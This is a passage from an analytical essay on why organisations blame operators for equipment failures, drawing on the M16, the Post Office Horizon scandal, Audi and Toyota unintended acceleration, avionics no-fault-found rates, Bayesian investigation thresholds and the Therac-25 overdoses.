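The Army's own review began in November 1967, three weeks after the Ichord report. Its panel, which sat in the Army Chief of Staff's office, collected more than 3,500 documents and surveyed units in Vietnam early in 1968. Interested Army agencies reviewed its drafts informally, and the agencies that would have to carry out its recommendations agreed to them in advance. The report stayed classified until 1984.

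Anyone who suspects self-protection will dislike that arrangement. But the panel printed the 1966 message about cleaning next to the evidence of soft cartridges, although it did not have to. Many of its findings favoured the Army, including that most soldiers it surveyed wanted to carry the M16 or its short version. Army reliability analysts also found that the M16 with the new buffer was about as reliable as the M14 it had replaced, though slightly more sensitive to maintenance and surroundings.

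### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon fits the self-protection view better than the M16 does. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu built and the British Post Office began introducing in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as self-employed contractors, entered each sale and payment, and the system calculated how much cash the branch should hold.

Sub-postmasters reported that Horizon showed shortfalls they could not explain. When they rang the helpline, staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office treated the missing money as their debt. A sub-postmaster who could not find the money had to repay it or sign accounts showing that the cash was there, because the branch could not otherwise start its next trading period. Those who signed such accounts appeared to have committed false accounting, and the Post Office could prosecute them for it.

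The Post Office investigated the reports, collected the money and brought most of the prosecutions itself. It also depended on Horizon to run thousands of branches, so none of the offices involved would have gained anything by finding a bug.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of sub-postmasters convicted between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number wrongly prosecuted at about 1,000. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026) reports that a government department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support.

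In 2019, a group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, won their High Court case against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the early version of the system was not remotely robust. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was sound to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

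After losing the first of the trials, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down for apparent bias. He refused, and Sir Peter Coulson refused it an appeal. That decision is still disputed, and Rose (2026), in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*, reports a suggestion that Coulson had backed Fraser because they were friends. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces a speech in which Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the Post Office's defence had cost more than £100 million of public money.

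The Post Office's large legal bill is weak evidence of self-protection, because an organisation that honestly thought it was facing hundreds of thieves might have spent as much. Two internal documents are stronger evidence. In the first, a report from August 2010, the Post Office manager Rod Ismay defended Horizon and advised against an independent review. One reason he gave was that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court and, if people thought it doubted its own system, halt its prosecutions. This reasoning comes close to the self-protection view. Ismay may well have believed that Horizon worked, but he still treated investigating it as a risk to the Post Office.

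In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister working on the prosecutions, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had known of bugs in Horizon and failed to disclose them when giving expert evidence. The people convicted with the help of that evidence did not see Clarke's advice until 2020. The Post Office's silence after July 2013 is very hard to defend as an honest mistake about software. At most, some managers may have told themselves that the bugs had not affected these particular cases.

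The first volume of Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry, published in July 2025, dealt with compensation and the human cost, which *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) calls "disastrous". *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* (The Independent) reports Williams's conclusion that Post Office bosses maintained that the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. "Should have known" could describe either someone who hid the truth or someone who never looked for it. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised on the day of publication and admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

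The inquiry's final report has taken longer than planned. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date and described even that as unlikely. The police are waiting for the report before they recommend any charges. Lloyd reports that the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people by the end of September 2026, which gives some idea of how large A can become when an organisation waits.

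### The presumption that computers work

English law made the Post Office's position easier to hold. In criminal cases, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). The prosecution could therefore present a shortfall on Horizon as evidence without first proving that Horizon was working correctly.

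Criminal courts used to apply the opposite rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at the time and that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* strongly criticises that decision. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. Civil courts had lost their equivalent rule in 1995, but according to Mayer Brown, no presumption of reliability replaced it.

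A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a malfunction, but the error logs belong to the maker. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords how someone can challenge a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. A sub-postmaster knew only that the cash did not match the figure on the screen, and the prosecution alleged the same mismatch.

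A serious argument for keeping some version of the rule is that criminal courts rely on breath-test machines, phone records and bank statements every day, and proving each computer sound would take up most of a prosecutor's time. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members' concern about "potentially severe consequences" if every case required such proof. But other countries require more than England does. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

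Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. In the March 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it, expecting ministers to pursue new court rules. The rule committee approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. The draft is modest, and the committee's agenda describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay rules, where the draft belonged. Arbuthnot had already pointed out that new court rules would leave the presumption in place.

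### What experiments show about motive

Documents like Ismay's are rare. Psychologists have instead tried to create the motive in controlled conditions and see what it does to people's judgement.

Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managers who doubt their own ability to manage. In a field study, these managers asked their staff for input less often than other managers, and their staff spoke up less. The staff's silence could have caused the managers' self-doubt, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They made some participants feel less capable as managers, then presented them with an employee who suggested an improvement. Those who felt less capable sought less input, rated the employee more harshly and were less willing to adopt the suggestion. A measure of ego defensiveness accounted for the difference.

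This supports part of the self-protection view, since feeling threatened was enough to make people reject useful information. Applying it to the M16 or Horizon takes some stretching. The participants faced a suggestion in a made-up job, with no dead soldiers or lawsuits. The Bureau of Ordnance's trouble in the torpedo case, at least on its own account, was too much confidence in its work, which is nearly the opposite of what Fast and colleagues manipulated. (An official can be sure of the torpedo and unsure of himself, of course.)

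People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame their failures on something else. Amy Mezulis and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies and found an average effect of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If engineers are like the people in those studies, a design team will tend to look outside the design for the cause of a failure, and the operator is the obvious candidate.

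Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975) that ordinary reasoning could produce much of the bias, even without a wish to look good. People usually intend and expect to succeed. When they do, they see the result as following from what they did, and when they fail, they look for whatever was different this time. When a soldier's rifle fails, an engineer who has watched the rifle work on the range a thousand times will ask what was different, and one difference is the soldier.

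The most useful experiment for separating self-interest from belief comes from research on legal disputes. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a real road accident claim and assigned one to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before the pair tried to negotiate a settlement, each person privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. They had no reason to distort their guesses, because the other side never saw them.

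Even though participants were paid for accurate predictions, when they knew their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than defendants did. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap fell to about $7,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. Knowing which side they were on changed how people read the evidence.

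Here self-interest produced a sincere belief, so it is hard to choose between the two as explanations. This also makes the self-protection view more plausible, because an organisation rarely keeps up a lie for fifteen years, but people who read every report from the defendant's side could keep making an honest error for that long. One possible remedy is to have someone read the file before they know who will pay.

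### Telling self-protection from honest error

Blaming users can be convenient for an organisation and still be partly correct, as the M16 shows. An Army team that visited Vietnam with Colt representatives in late 1966 found many rifles in very poor condition and shortages of cleaning equipment. An officer who saw those rifles had good reason to believe that dirt caused jams. Inspecting rifles in camp could not show him how much of the jamming dirt explained. For that he would have needed a comparison, for example between clean and dirty rifles tested with both powders.

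Post Office investigators could also have been sincere. Fujitsu assured them that the system worked, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. Some did so because prosecutors offered to drop a theft charge if they admitted false accounting. An investigator who did not consider how the Post Office had obtained such a plea would have taken it as evidence of another dishonest sub-postmaster.

Since the denials look alike from outside, the best evidence is usually what people wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it. If officials give the same explanation in private as in public, they probably believe it. The 1966 message about dirty rifles was internal Army traffic, so it is evidence that at least the men who sent it were sincere. Clarke's advice is strong evidence against the Post Office managers who read it and kept quiet. Private papers cannot rule out bias, though, because the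 participants in Babcock's experiment were biased and would still have passed this check.

How an organisation treats a cheap test also says something about its motives. People who believe in a product should expect it to pass, and so be willing to run the test unless it costs more than it is worth. Refusing because the result might have to go to a court, as Ismay advised, is hard to explain without self-protection. The Army's choice of powder for Colt's acceptance tests looks bad for the same reason, although officials under pressure to deliver rifles in wartime may have thought more about the schedule than about blame.

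The most useful comparison would be between people who have the same evidence but different amounts to lose. If self-protection drives the denials, officials who approved a design should reject more reports about it than equally expert officials who arrived later, and a maker should become more sceptical when a lawsuit begins. If the cause is honest error, the later arrivals should make the same mistake until better evidence appears. An organisation could test this by taking old reports whose true cause it now knows, removing the product's name, and giving them to reviewers inside and outside the responsible department.

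The Post Office may offer a rough version of that comparison. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll found that Capture, a simpler program some branches used before Horizon, was also likely to have been faulty. The Post Office's present leaders have less to lose than their predecessors did, because they did not prosecute anyone over Capture, they have apologised for Horizon, and the government is paying the compensation. Yet *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office opposed the first Capture appeal in 2026, despite an influential group telling it that there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

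Fear of personal blame does not explain that well. The Post Office may be protecting itself as an institution, or its lawyers may think that a probably faulty program does not make every conviction based on it unsafe. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software that came before Horizon. If the investigation finds fault reports that the Post Office held when it brought those prosecutions, the second explanation will be much harder to believe.

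## The view that doubting operators is usually reasonable

Complaints about equipment are often mistaken, though the Horizon prosecutions make this easy to forget. American submarine captains claimed about twice as many sinkings in 1942 as Japanese records supported, and the Army team that went to Vietnam did find dirty rifles. On this view, most field failure reports come from something other than a design defect, and a maker that investigates every one will have too few engineers for the reports that matter.

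The volume of reports limits how many an organisation can investigate. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), usually receives 30,000 to 40,000 complaints a year from drivers. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), it received more than 65,000 in 2010. Its staff read each one, but they cannot inspect that many cars, so they have to decide which drivers to doubt.

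### No-fault-found rates

When a crew reports an electronic fault, mechanics remove the suspect unit and send it to a workshop for testing, so airlines have figures on how often the workshop finds no fault. In September 1995, British Airways' chief development engineer for avionics told an industry meeting that the workshop found no fault in 38% of such units, which cost the airline £34 million a year. The aviation journalist Hardeman reported that Thai Airways gave a rate of more than 50% at the same meeting.

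Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1*, put the usual No Fault Found rate for avionics at 30 to 50%. The range is an estimate by most avionics engineers, so it is weaker evidence than an airline's count. In their example, a fleet flies 30,000 hours a year with a unit that fails every 300 hours. The airline sends back 100 units a year at £10,000 each, so if half have no detectable fault, it spends £500,000 a year on those units. NCMS's *Reducing No Fault Found and Improving Operational Availability through Intermittent Fault Detection* puts the annual cost to the US Defense Department at $2 billion.

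These figures don't show that crews are wrong a third to a half of the time. Mechanics who need to get an aircraft back into service may replace three units at once because that is quicker than working out which one failed. If one was faulty, the crew's report was correct, yet the workshop records two units with no fault found. Removing an average of 1.6 units for each faulty one would have given British Airways a no-fault-found rate of about 38% even if its crews had always been right.

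The workshop can also miss a fault. NCMS describes units that go back and forth between the field and the depot because conventional tests don't catch an intermittent fault. It suggests checking whether a type of unit passes its tests more often as it ages. If it does, a physical fault is probably present, since there is no obvious reason for crews to be mistaken more often as their equipment wears out. Some British aerospace engineers prefer the term "fault not found", which allows that a fault may exist. A construction vehicle manufacturer told Khan and colleagues that a new name would change nothing.

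Better tracking can reduce the no-fault-found rate. Aviation Today (2005) reports that the aircraft maker Dassault Falcon cut its no-fault-found cases by up to 30% by following units through the system and visiting operators and repair shops. Most of the cases had a logical explanation. The rate therefore depends heavily on how mechanics remove units and how workshops test them, so it is a poor measure of how often operators are wrong. Measuring operator error requires evidence of what the operator did, which investigators eventually obtained for cars that reportedly accelerated on their own.

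### The Audi 5000

In the 1980s, many American drivers reported that their cars had leapt forwards or backwards, often just after they shifted out of Park, and that the brakes had not stopped them. By early 1982, according to Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of Audi, 107 people had complained to the company about such accidents in the Audi 5000. Audi said it could find nothing wrong with the cars and suggested that floor mats were catching the accelerator.

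Recalls of the Audi 5000 changed the shape of the accelerator pedal in 1982 and raised the brake pedal in 1983, but the complaints continued. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, NHTSA calculated 556 complaints per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 per 100,000 for all cars.

NHTSA asked the Transportation Systems Center, a government research centre, to investigate. If the drivers were right, the throttle had opened and the brakes had failed together, and then both had recovered without leaving any physical evidence. The researchers found no combination of faults that would do this. They concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both pedals at once, which engineers call pedal misapplication.

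The centre then studied ten models from several makers. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989) concluded that pedal misapplication was the most probable cause of the vast majority of incidents in which investigators found no malfunction. It cites three experiments in which researchers surprised drivers with a surge of power. The 331 participants pressed the accelerator by mistake four times in total. *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles* (Tomerlin and Vernoy, 1990) reports another experiment, in which participants made 26 pedal errors during static tests, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration.

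A very rare error can still produce many complaints. Multinational Monitor estimated that a quarter of a million Audi 5000s were on American roads. If each left a parking space twice a day, they would make about 180 million departures a year, and one mistake per million departures would cause about 180 incidents. Each of those drivers might be careful and honest, and might never have made the mistake before.

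The best evidence came from a shift-lock, a device that stops the driver from shifting out of Park without pressing the brake. Between September 1986 and November 1988, the complaint rate for Audis with the lock was about 60% lower than for those without it. The difference is hard to explain if the brakes were failing while drivers pressed them, because the lock did not change the brakes. But it does not rule out engine surges, since a driver whose foot is already on the brake can hold the car in place during a surge.

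Some Audi 5000s did have a defective idle stabiliser, an electronic device that regulates engine speed when the driver is not accelerating. The defect could cause a surge of up to 0.3 g for less than two seconds, which was too weak to explain the accidents but might have startled a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. Pollard and Sussman also found that stopping some cars with the throttle wide open took more force than weaker drivers could apply, so a driver with a stuck throttle might sincerely report that the brakes had failed.

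Carelessness could explain why Audi's complaint rate was 20 times the average only if Audi buyers were far more careless than other drivers. Television coverage accounted for some of the difference, and the researchers suspected that the unfamiliar pedal and seating layout also contributed. Audi had good reason to doubt what drivers said about their brakes, but less reason to think that the car played no part in their mistakes.

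### Toyota and the event recorders

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors and a computer. Many drivers who reported unintended acceleration suspected the electronics. NHTSA searched the 426,911 complaints it had received about all makes between January 2000 and 5 March 2010 and found about 9,700 that described unintended acceleration in cars from the 1998 model year onwards. Of these, 3,054 concerned Toyotas.

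Investigators of the Audi had relied mostly on drivers' memories and inspections after the event. By 2010, some Toyotas had event data recorders, which store information from the seconds before a crash, including the car's speed, the accelerator signal and whether the brake-light switch was on. That year, NHTSA inspected 58 cars whose crashes people had blamed on unintended acceleration. It also checked the recorders' accuracy, partly by comparing their readings with those of independent instruments on a test track.

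Six cars had no usable recording, and another 12 incidents did not involve unintended acceleration. That left 40 cases. In one, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. NHTSA attributed the other 39 to pedal misapplication. In 29 of those, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second or so. The accelerator signal stayed steady or rose in 35 of the 39. More than half of the 39 happened during parking.

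This is strong evidence that most of these drivers were wrong. The accelerator signal alone would not be enough, since a faulty sensor could produce the same signal as a pressed pedal, but the brake-light switch separately indicates whether the driver braked. However, the sample was not random. NHTSA chose recent crashes in cars with accessible recorders and owners who agreed to an inspection, and a recorder might not store anything in a minor collision.

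NHTSA also asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to the design and searched more than 280,000 lines of software for a path that could open the throttle. They tested six cars from drivers who had complained and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that the engineers found no electronic cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described.

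They did find two ways it could happen in theory. One was a software malfunction that the monitoring system failed to detect. The other was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together produced the signal of a pressed pedal. Both faults had to fall within a narrow range of resistance and occur in the right order. If such pairs were occurring on the road, many more cars should have had faults that fell just outside the range and triggered a warning code. Warranty records showed few of these codes.

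One pedal from a customer's car contained an electrical short caused by a tin whisker, a tiny crystal of tin. The short made the car jerk when the driver pressed the accelerator, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle, and the brakes still worked. NASA wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

Toyota (2011) reported similar results from more than 4,000 inspections of its own. It attributed complaints to floor mats, pedal misapplication and normal changes in engine speed, such as a faster idle after a cold start. Toyota had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the recorder data mostly support it.

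### The defects Toyota concealed

Toyota's cars nevertheless had two mechanical defects. An unsecured rubber floor mat could trap a fully pressed accelerator, and some pedals contained a plastic part that could make them stick partway.

NHTSA opened an investigation into the floor mats in March 2007 on the basis of five complaints. They described something quite different from a car that leaps forward in a car park. The drivers had accelerated deliberately, to join a motorway for example, and the car had kept accelerating after they lifted their foot. Some travelled for miles at high speed because they didn't know how to switch off an engine that had a button instead of a key. Pumping the brakes made braking harder, because an open throttle prevents the engine from restoring the vacuum that assists the brakes.

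Toyota had already recalled 55,000 floor mats when, on 28 August 2009, a Lexus lent out by a dealer crashed near San Diego, killing a family of four. The car had the wrong floor mat, and investigators found that the fire had fused the accelerator to it. Three days before the crash, another customer had driven the same car and complained that the mat trapped the pedal. After the crash, Toyota recalled millions of cars to change their pedals, and in January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million for sticky pedals.

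Toyota had known more than it told the regulator. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, sets out what the company admitted. In 2007, while Toyota was denying that any cars needed a recall, its internal investigation found that the design of several models made it easier for a floor mat to trap the accelerator pedal. Employees celebrated when only the mats were recalled, because changing the pedals might have cost more than $100 million.

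Sticky pedals appeared in Europe in 2008, and Toyota began changing the part there in 2009. By 9 September 2009, an employee in the United States had listed 39 warranty cases that might involve the same fault, and on 17 September Toyota reproduced the fault in an American pedal. In October, Toyota cancelled the planned design change for American cars so that NHTSA would not learn of the problem, and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing. Toyota later gave Congress a timeline that made it look as if the company had discovered the fault in October.

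Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion, and prosecutors deferred a charge of wire fraud for three years. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the judge who accepted the agreement called the case a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct". Toyota was probably right that most of the drivers who blamed its electronics were mistaken, but it was also deceiving the public about its pedals and mats. NHTSA did not blame pedal misapplication for the rare, prolonged incidents at high speed, which were the most dangerous.

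### When a doubtful report is worth investigating

In an invented example, a manufacturer receives 2,000 reports, and 5% of them reflect a real defect. Its bench test reproduces 40% of the real defects and wrongly confirms 1% of the other reports.

| | Test confirms a fault | Test finds no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defect | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Another cause | 19 | 1,881 | 1,900 |
| Total | 59 | 1,941 | 2,000 |

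When the test confirms a fault, the chance of a real defect rises from 5% to 68%. When it finds nothing, the chance falls only slightly:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1%.

The test is good at confirming defects, but it misses so many that there are more real defects among the reports with no fault found than among the confirmed ones.

Now suppose a full investigation costs $50,000 and would reveal any defect, and that missing a defect costs $10 million. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability of a defect, p, satisfies

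p × $10 million > $50,000,

which means that p must be above 0.5%. At 3.1%, closing the file carries an expected loss of about $309,000, roughly six times the cost of investigating. The maker can be 97% sure that the operator or some other cause is to blame and still be making a mistake when it closes the file. To get below 0.5%, it would need five failed attempts to reproduce the fault, and they would have to be independent. Running the same test five times on the same quiet bench would not be enough.

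A maker could fairly object that many reports may come from the same defect. If the 60 real reports shared a single cause, the maker would spend $97 million investigating all 1,941 unconfirmed reports to avoid one loss of $10 million. It could instead investigate a random 50 for $2.5 million, with about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 60. It could do better still by starting with the most dangerous reports and those that resemble each other.

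A maker that leaves injured drivers to bear most of the $10 million will use a threshold much higher than 0.5%. The calculation supports doubting individual operators, but it is little justification for ignoring dangerous complaints as a group.

### Clusters of reports

One report of a stalled engine may mean little, but eight similar ones in a month deserve attention. Suppose a product normally attracts two reports a month, and that they arrive independently at a steady average rate. The number in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of eight or more is

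1 − e⁻² × (2⁰/0! + 2¹/1! + … + 2⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0011.

That is about once in 900 months, or 75 years. A maker that sees such a month should suspect that something has changed, even if it can explain each report as operator error.

A maker that watches 100 products will see a month like this about every nine months by chance, so it needs either a stricter threshold or a second check before it issues a warning. Reports are also often not independent, because people complain when they hear that others have. Complaints about AI models are noisy and have the same problem.

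The Toyota complaints show how much publicity can affect reporting. Of the complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas that NHTSA analysed, 71% arrived after the company announced its pedal recall in October 2009. Of the 75 complaints about fatal incidents, 22 involved vehicles without electronic throttles, so the electronics could not have caused those incidents.

NHTSA could partly separate new incidents from the effect of publicity by comparing each complaint's date with the incident's. Over the previous decade, drivers had filed 64% of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of those about unintended acceleration were filed that soon, and about a quarter described incidents more than a year old. Much of the surge therefore came from people reporting old incidents. A maker that wants to spot a new defect should count incidents by the date they happened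 and give most weight to those that operators reported before the news coverage.

### Where the base rate comes from

Because makers take the base rate from their own closed files, wrongly dismissed reports can lower it. In the illustrative example, 5% of reports reflect a real defect. If the maker closes every unconfirmed report as the operator's fault, its files will show defects in only 59 of 2,000 reports, or about 3%. If this low rate persuades managers to save money by testing only half of next year's reports and closing the rest, the recorded rate will fall to about 1.5%, even though the product hasn't changed.

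NHTSA's handling of sudden acceleration carries some of this risk. According to the National Academies, the agency's investigators sort new complaints using the signs of pedal misapplication described in the 1989 study. A driver who reports sudden power and brakes that don't work at low speed therefore fits a pattern of driver error before anyone has inspected the car. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the advocacy group Public Citizen, complained in KPBS's *Runaway Cars* (2010) that officials had mostly dismissed later cases because they assumed the driver had panicked.

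Some critics reject the 1989 conclusion itself. *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident* (2024), a paper on a car-safety campaign group's website, objects that NHTSA still cites it when refusing petitions for new investigations. The paper suggests how the Audi's brakes could seem ineffective during an incident and work normally afterwards. *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (Belt, 2025) also argues that the study was wrong. But weak brakes would not explain the Toyota recordings in which the brake-light switch never came on.

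Those recordings don't depend on how anyone classified earlier complaints, so they make it reasonable to doubt a driver who reports that a Toyota suddenly accelerated in a car park. They provide much less evidence about a driver whose pedal stuck on a motorway. In the second-largest group of complaints about the 2007 to 2010 Camry, the car kept going after the driver had accelerated hard and released the pedal. These incidents generally coincided with a trapped pedal. A single base rate for all unintended acceleration would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of report.

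A rate based on complaints can also miss a defect almost entirely. By early 2011, NHTSA had matched only one driver's complaint to the sticky pedal, though it thought others might also be related. One in 3,054 is about 0.03%, far below the 0.5% threshold in the example, yet the defect led to a recall of 2.3 million cars. The better evidence was in Toyota's warranty files and its reports from Europe.

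A maker could check its base rate by regularly picking closed files at random and having people who did not close them investigate each one fully. If the investigators keep finding operator mistakes, the maker has good grounds for its doubts. If they find defects, it can estimate how many more are in the files it did not reopen.

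## The view that the warnings are never put together

Reopening closed files can correct a base rate only if the maker has the files. Reports of the same defect often end up with different hospitals, dealers, insurers and departments. On this view, a maker can blame operators for years without anyone acting in bad faith, because each report reaches someone who sees one case and has a sensible local explanation for it, and nobody compares the cases.

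Suppose doctors think the odds are 1,000 to 1 against their radiotherapy machine being able to burn a patient, and that an unexplained burn is 20 times as likely if the machine can cause one. One burn shortens the odds to 50 to 1 against, a probability of about 2%, so the doctors are right to look for another cause first. If three hospitals have one burn each, the doctors at each will do the same. But someone who knew about all three burns would multiply the original odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 and get 8 to 1 in favour, or about 89%.

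### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Nobody officially investigated the accidents as a series, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

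The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment. The beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. In electron treatment, magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at close to full strength.

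An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. Its 1983 safety analysis covered hardware failures but excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without explaining the number.

### Marietta and Hamilton

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman was receiving treatment at a hospital in Marietta, Georgia, after breast cancer surgery. She felt intense heat and told the technician he had burned her, but he replied that this was impossible. When her skin reddened, her doctor first attributed it to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. About two weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her.

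Still asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. He eventually estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. She lost her breast and the use of her arm, and she sued. AECL's quality assurance manager later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that before the lawsuit the company had heard only "some rather odd questions" from Still.

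The second accident happened on 26 July in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed an error message and "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time the machine stopped, until it locked after the fifth pause. Operators routinely did this because Therac-25s stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The patient felt a tingling shock in her hip, and an AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, but had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

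This time AECL accepted that the machine had injured someone and sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the fault. AECL suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. The switches sent a three-digit binary code, and AECL worked out that one wrong digit could make the position ambiguous. It changed the system so that the code would still identify the position if one switch failed, and altered the software to check that the turntable was moving properly.

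AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But it told the FDA that it could not be firm on the exact cause of the accident. These statements are hard to reconcile, because AECL could not calculate how much danger it had removed without knowing what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner suggest that the figure may have come from multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of other safety devices, which would mean that AECL had again left out the software.

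In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a stronger remedy, a potentiometer to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation regulator also asked for an independent check, and for the machine to lock after a dose error. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three, but it did not install the potentiometer.

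AECL had also written to four American users in August, telling them to check the turntable by eye until further notice. It did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

### The stripes at Yakima

In December 1985, a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed red parallel stripes on her hip after treatment. Slotted trays that held blocks in the beam could have produced the pattern, but the staff had thrown the blocking arrangement away before they recognised that the reaction was abnormal. They ruled out chemotherapy because it should have affected other treated areas too. She slept with a heating pad, so they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes.

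The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. AECL replied on 24 February with two pages of technical reasons why neither the Therac-25 nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to this or any other patient. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

The Yakima physicist later said that AECL's claim about the five orders of magnitude had kept him and his colleagues from believing there had been an overdose. That claim rested on a guess about a switch in Hamilton, so the guess helped to end the Yakima investigation. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, AECL did not investigate the Yakima injury.

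The hospital's experience fits the view well. Its staff tested every explanation they could think of, but they had not heard about the accidents in Hamilton and Marietta. A year later, a second patient at Yakima developed the same kind of stripes after an overdose. This second case led the staff to re-examine the first patient. They found a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under her skin, and concluded that the machine had injured her as well.

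### How Tyler reproduced the fault

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed.

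The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose struck him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The displayed dose was wrong because the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the measuring instruments. A sheet on the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low.

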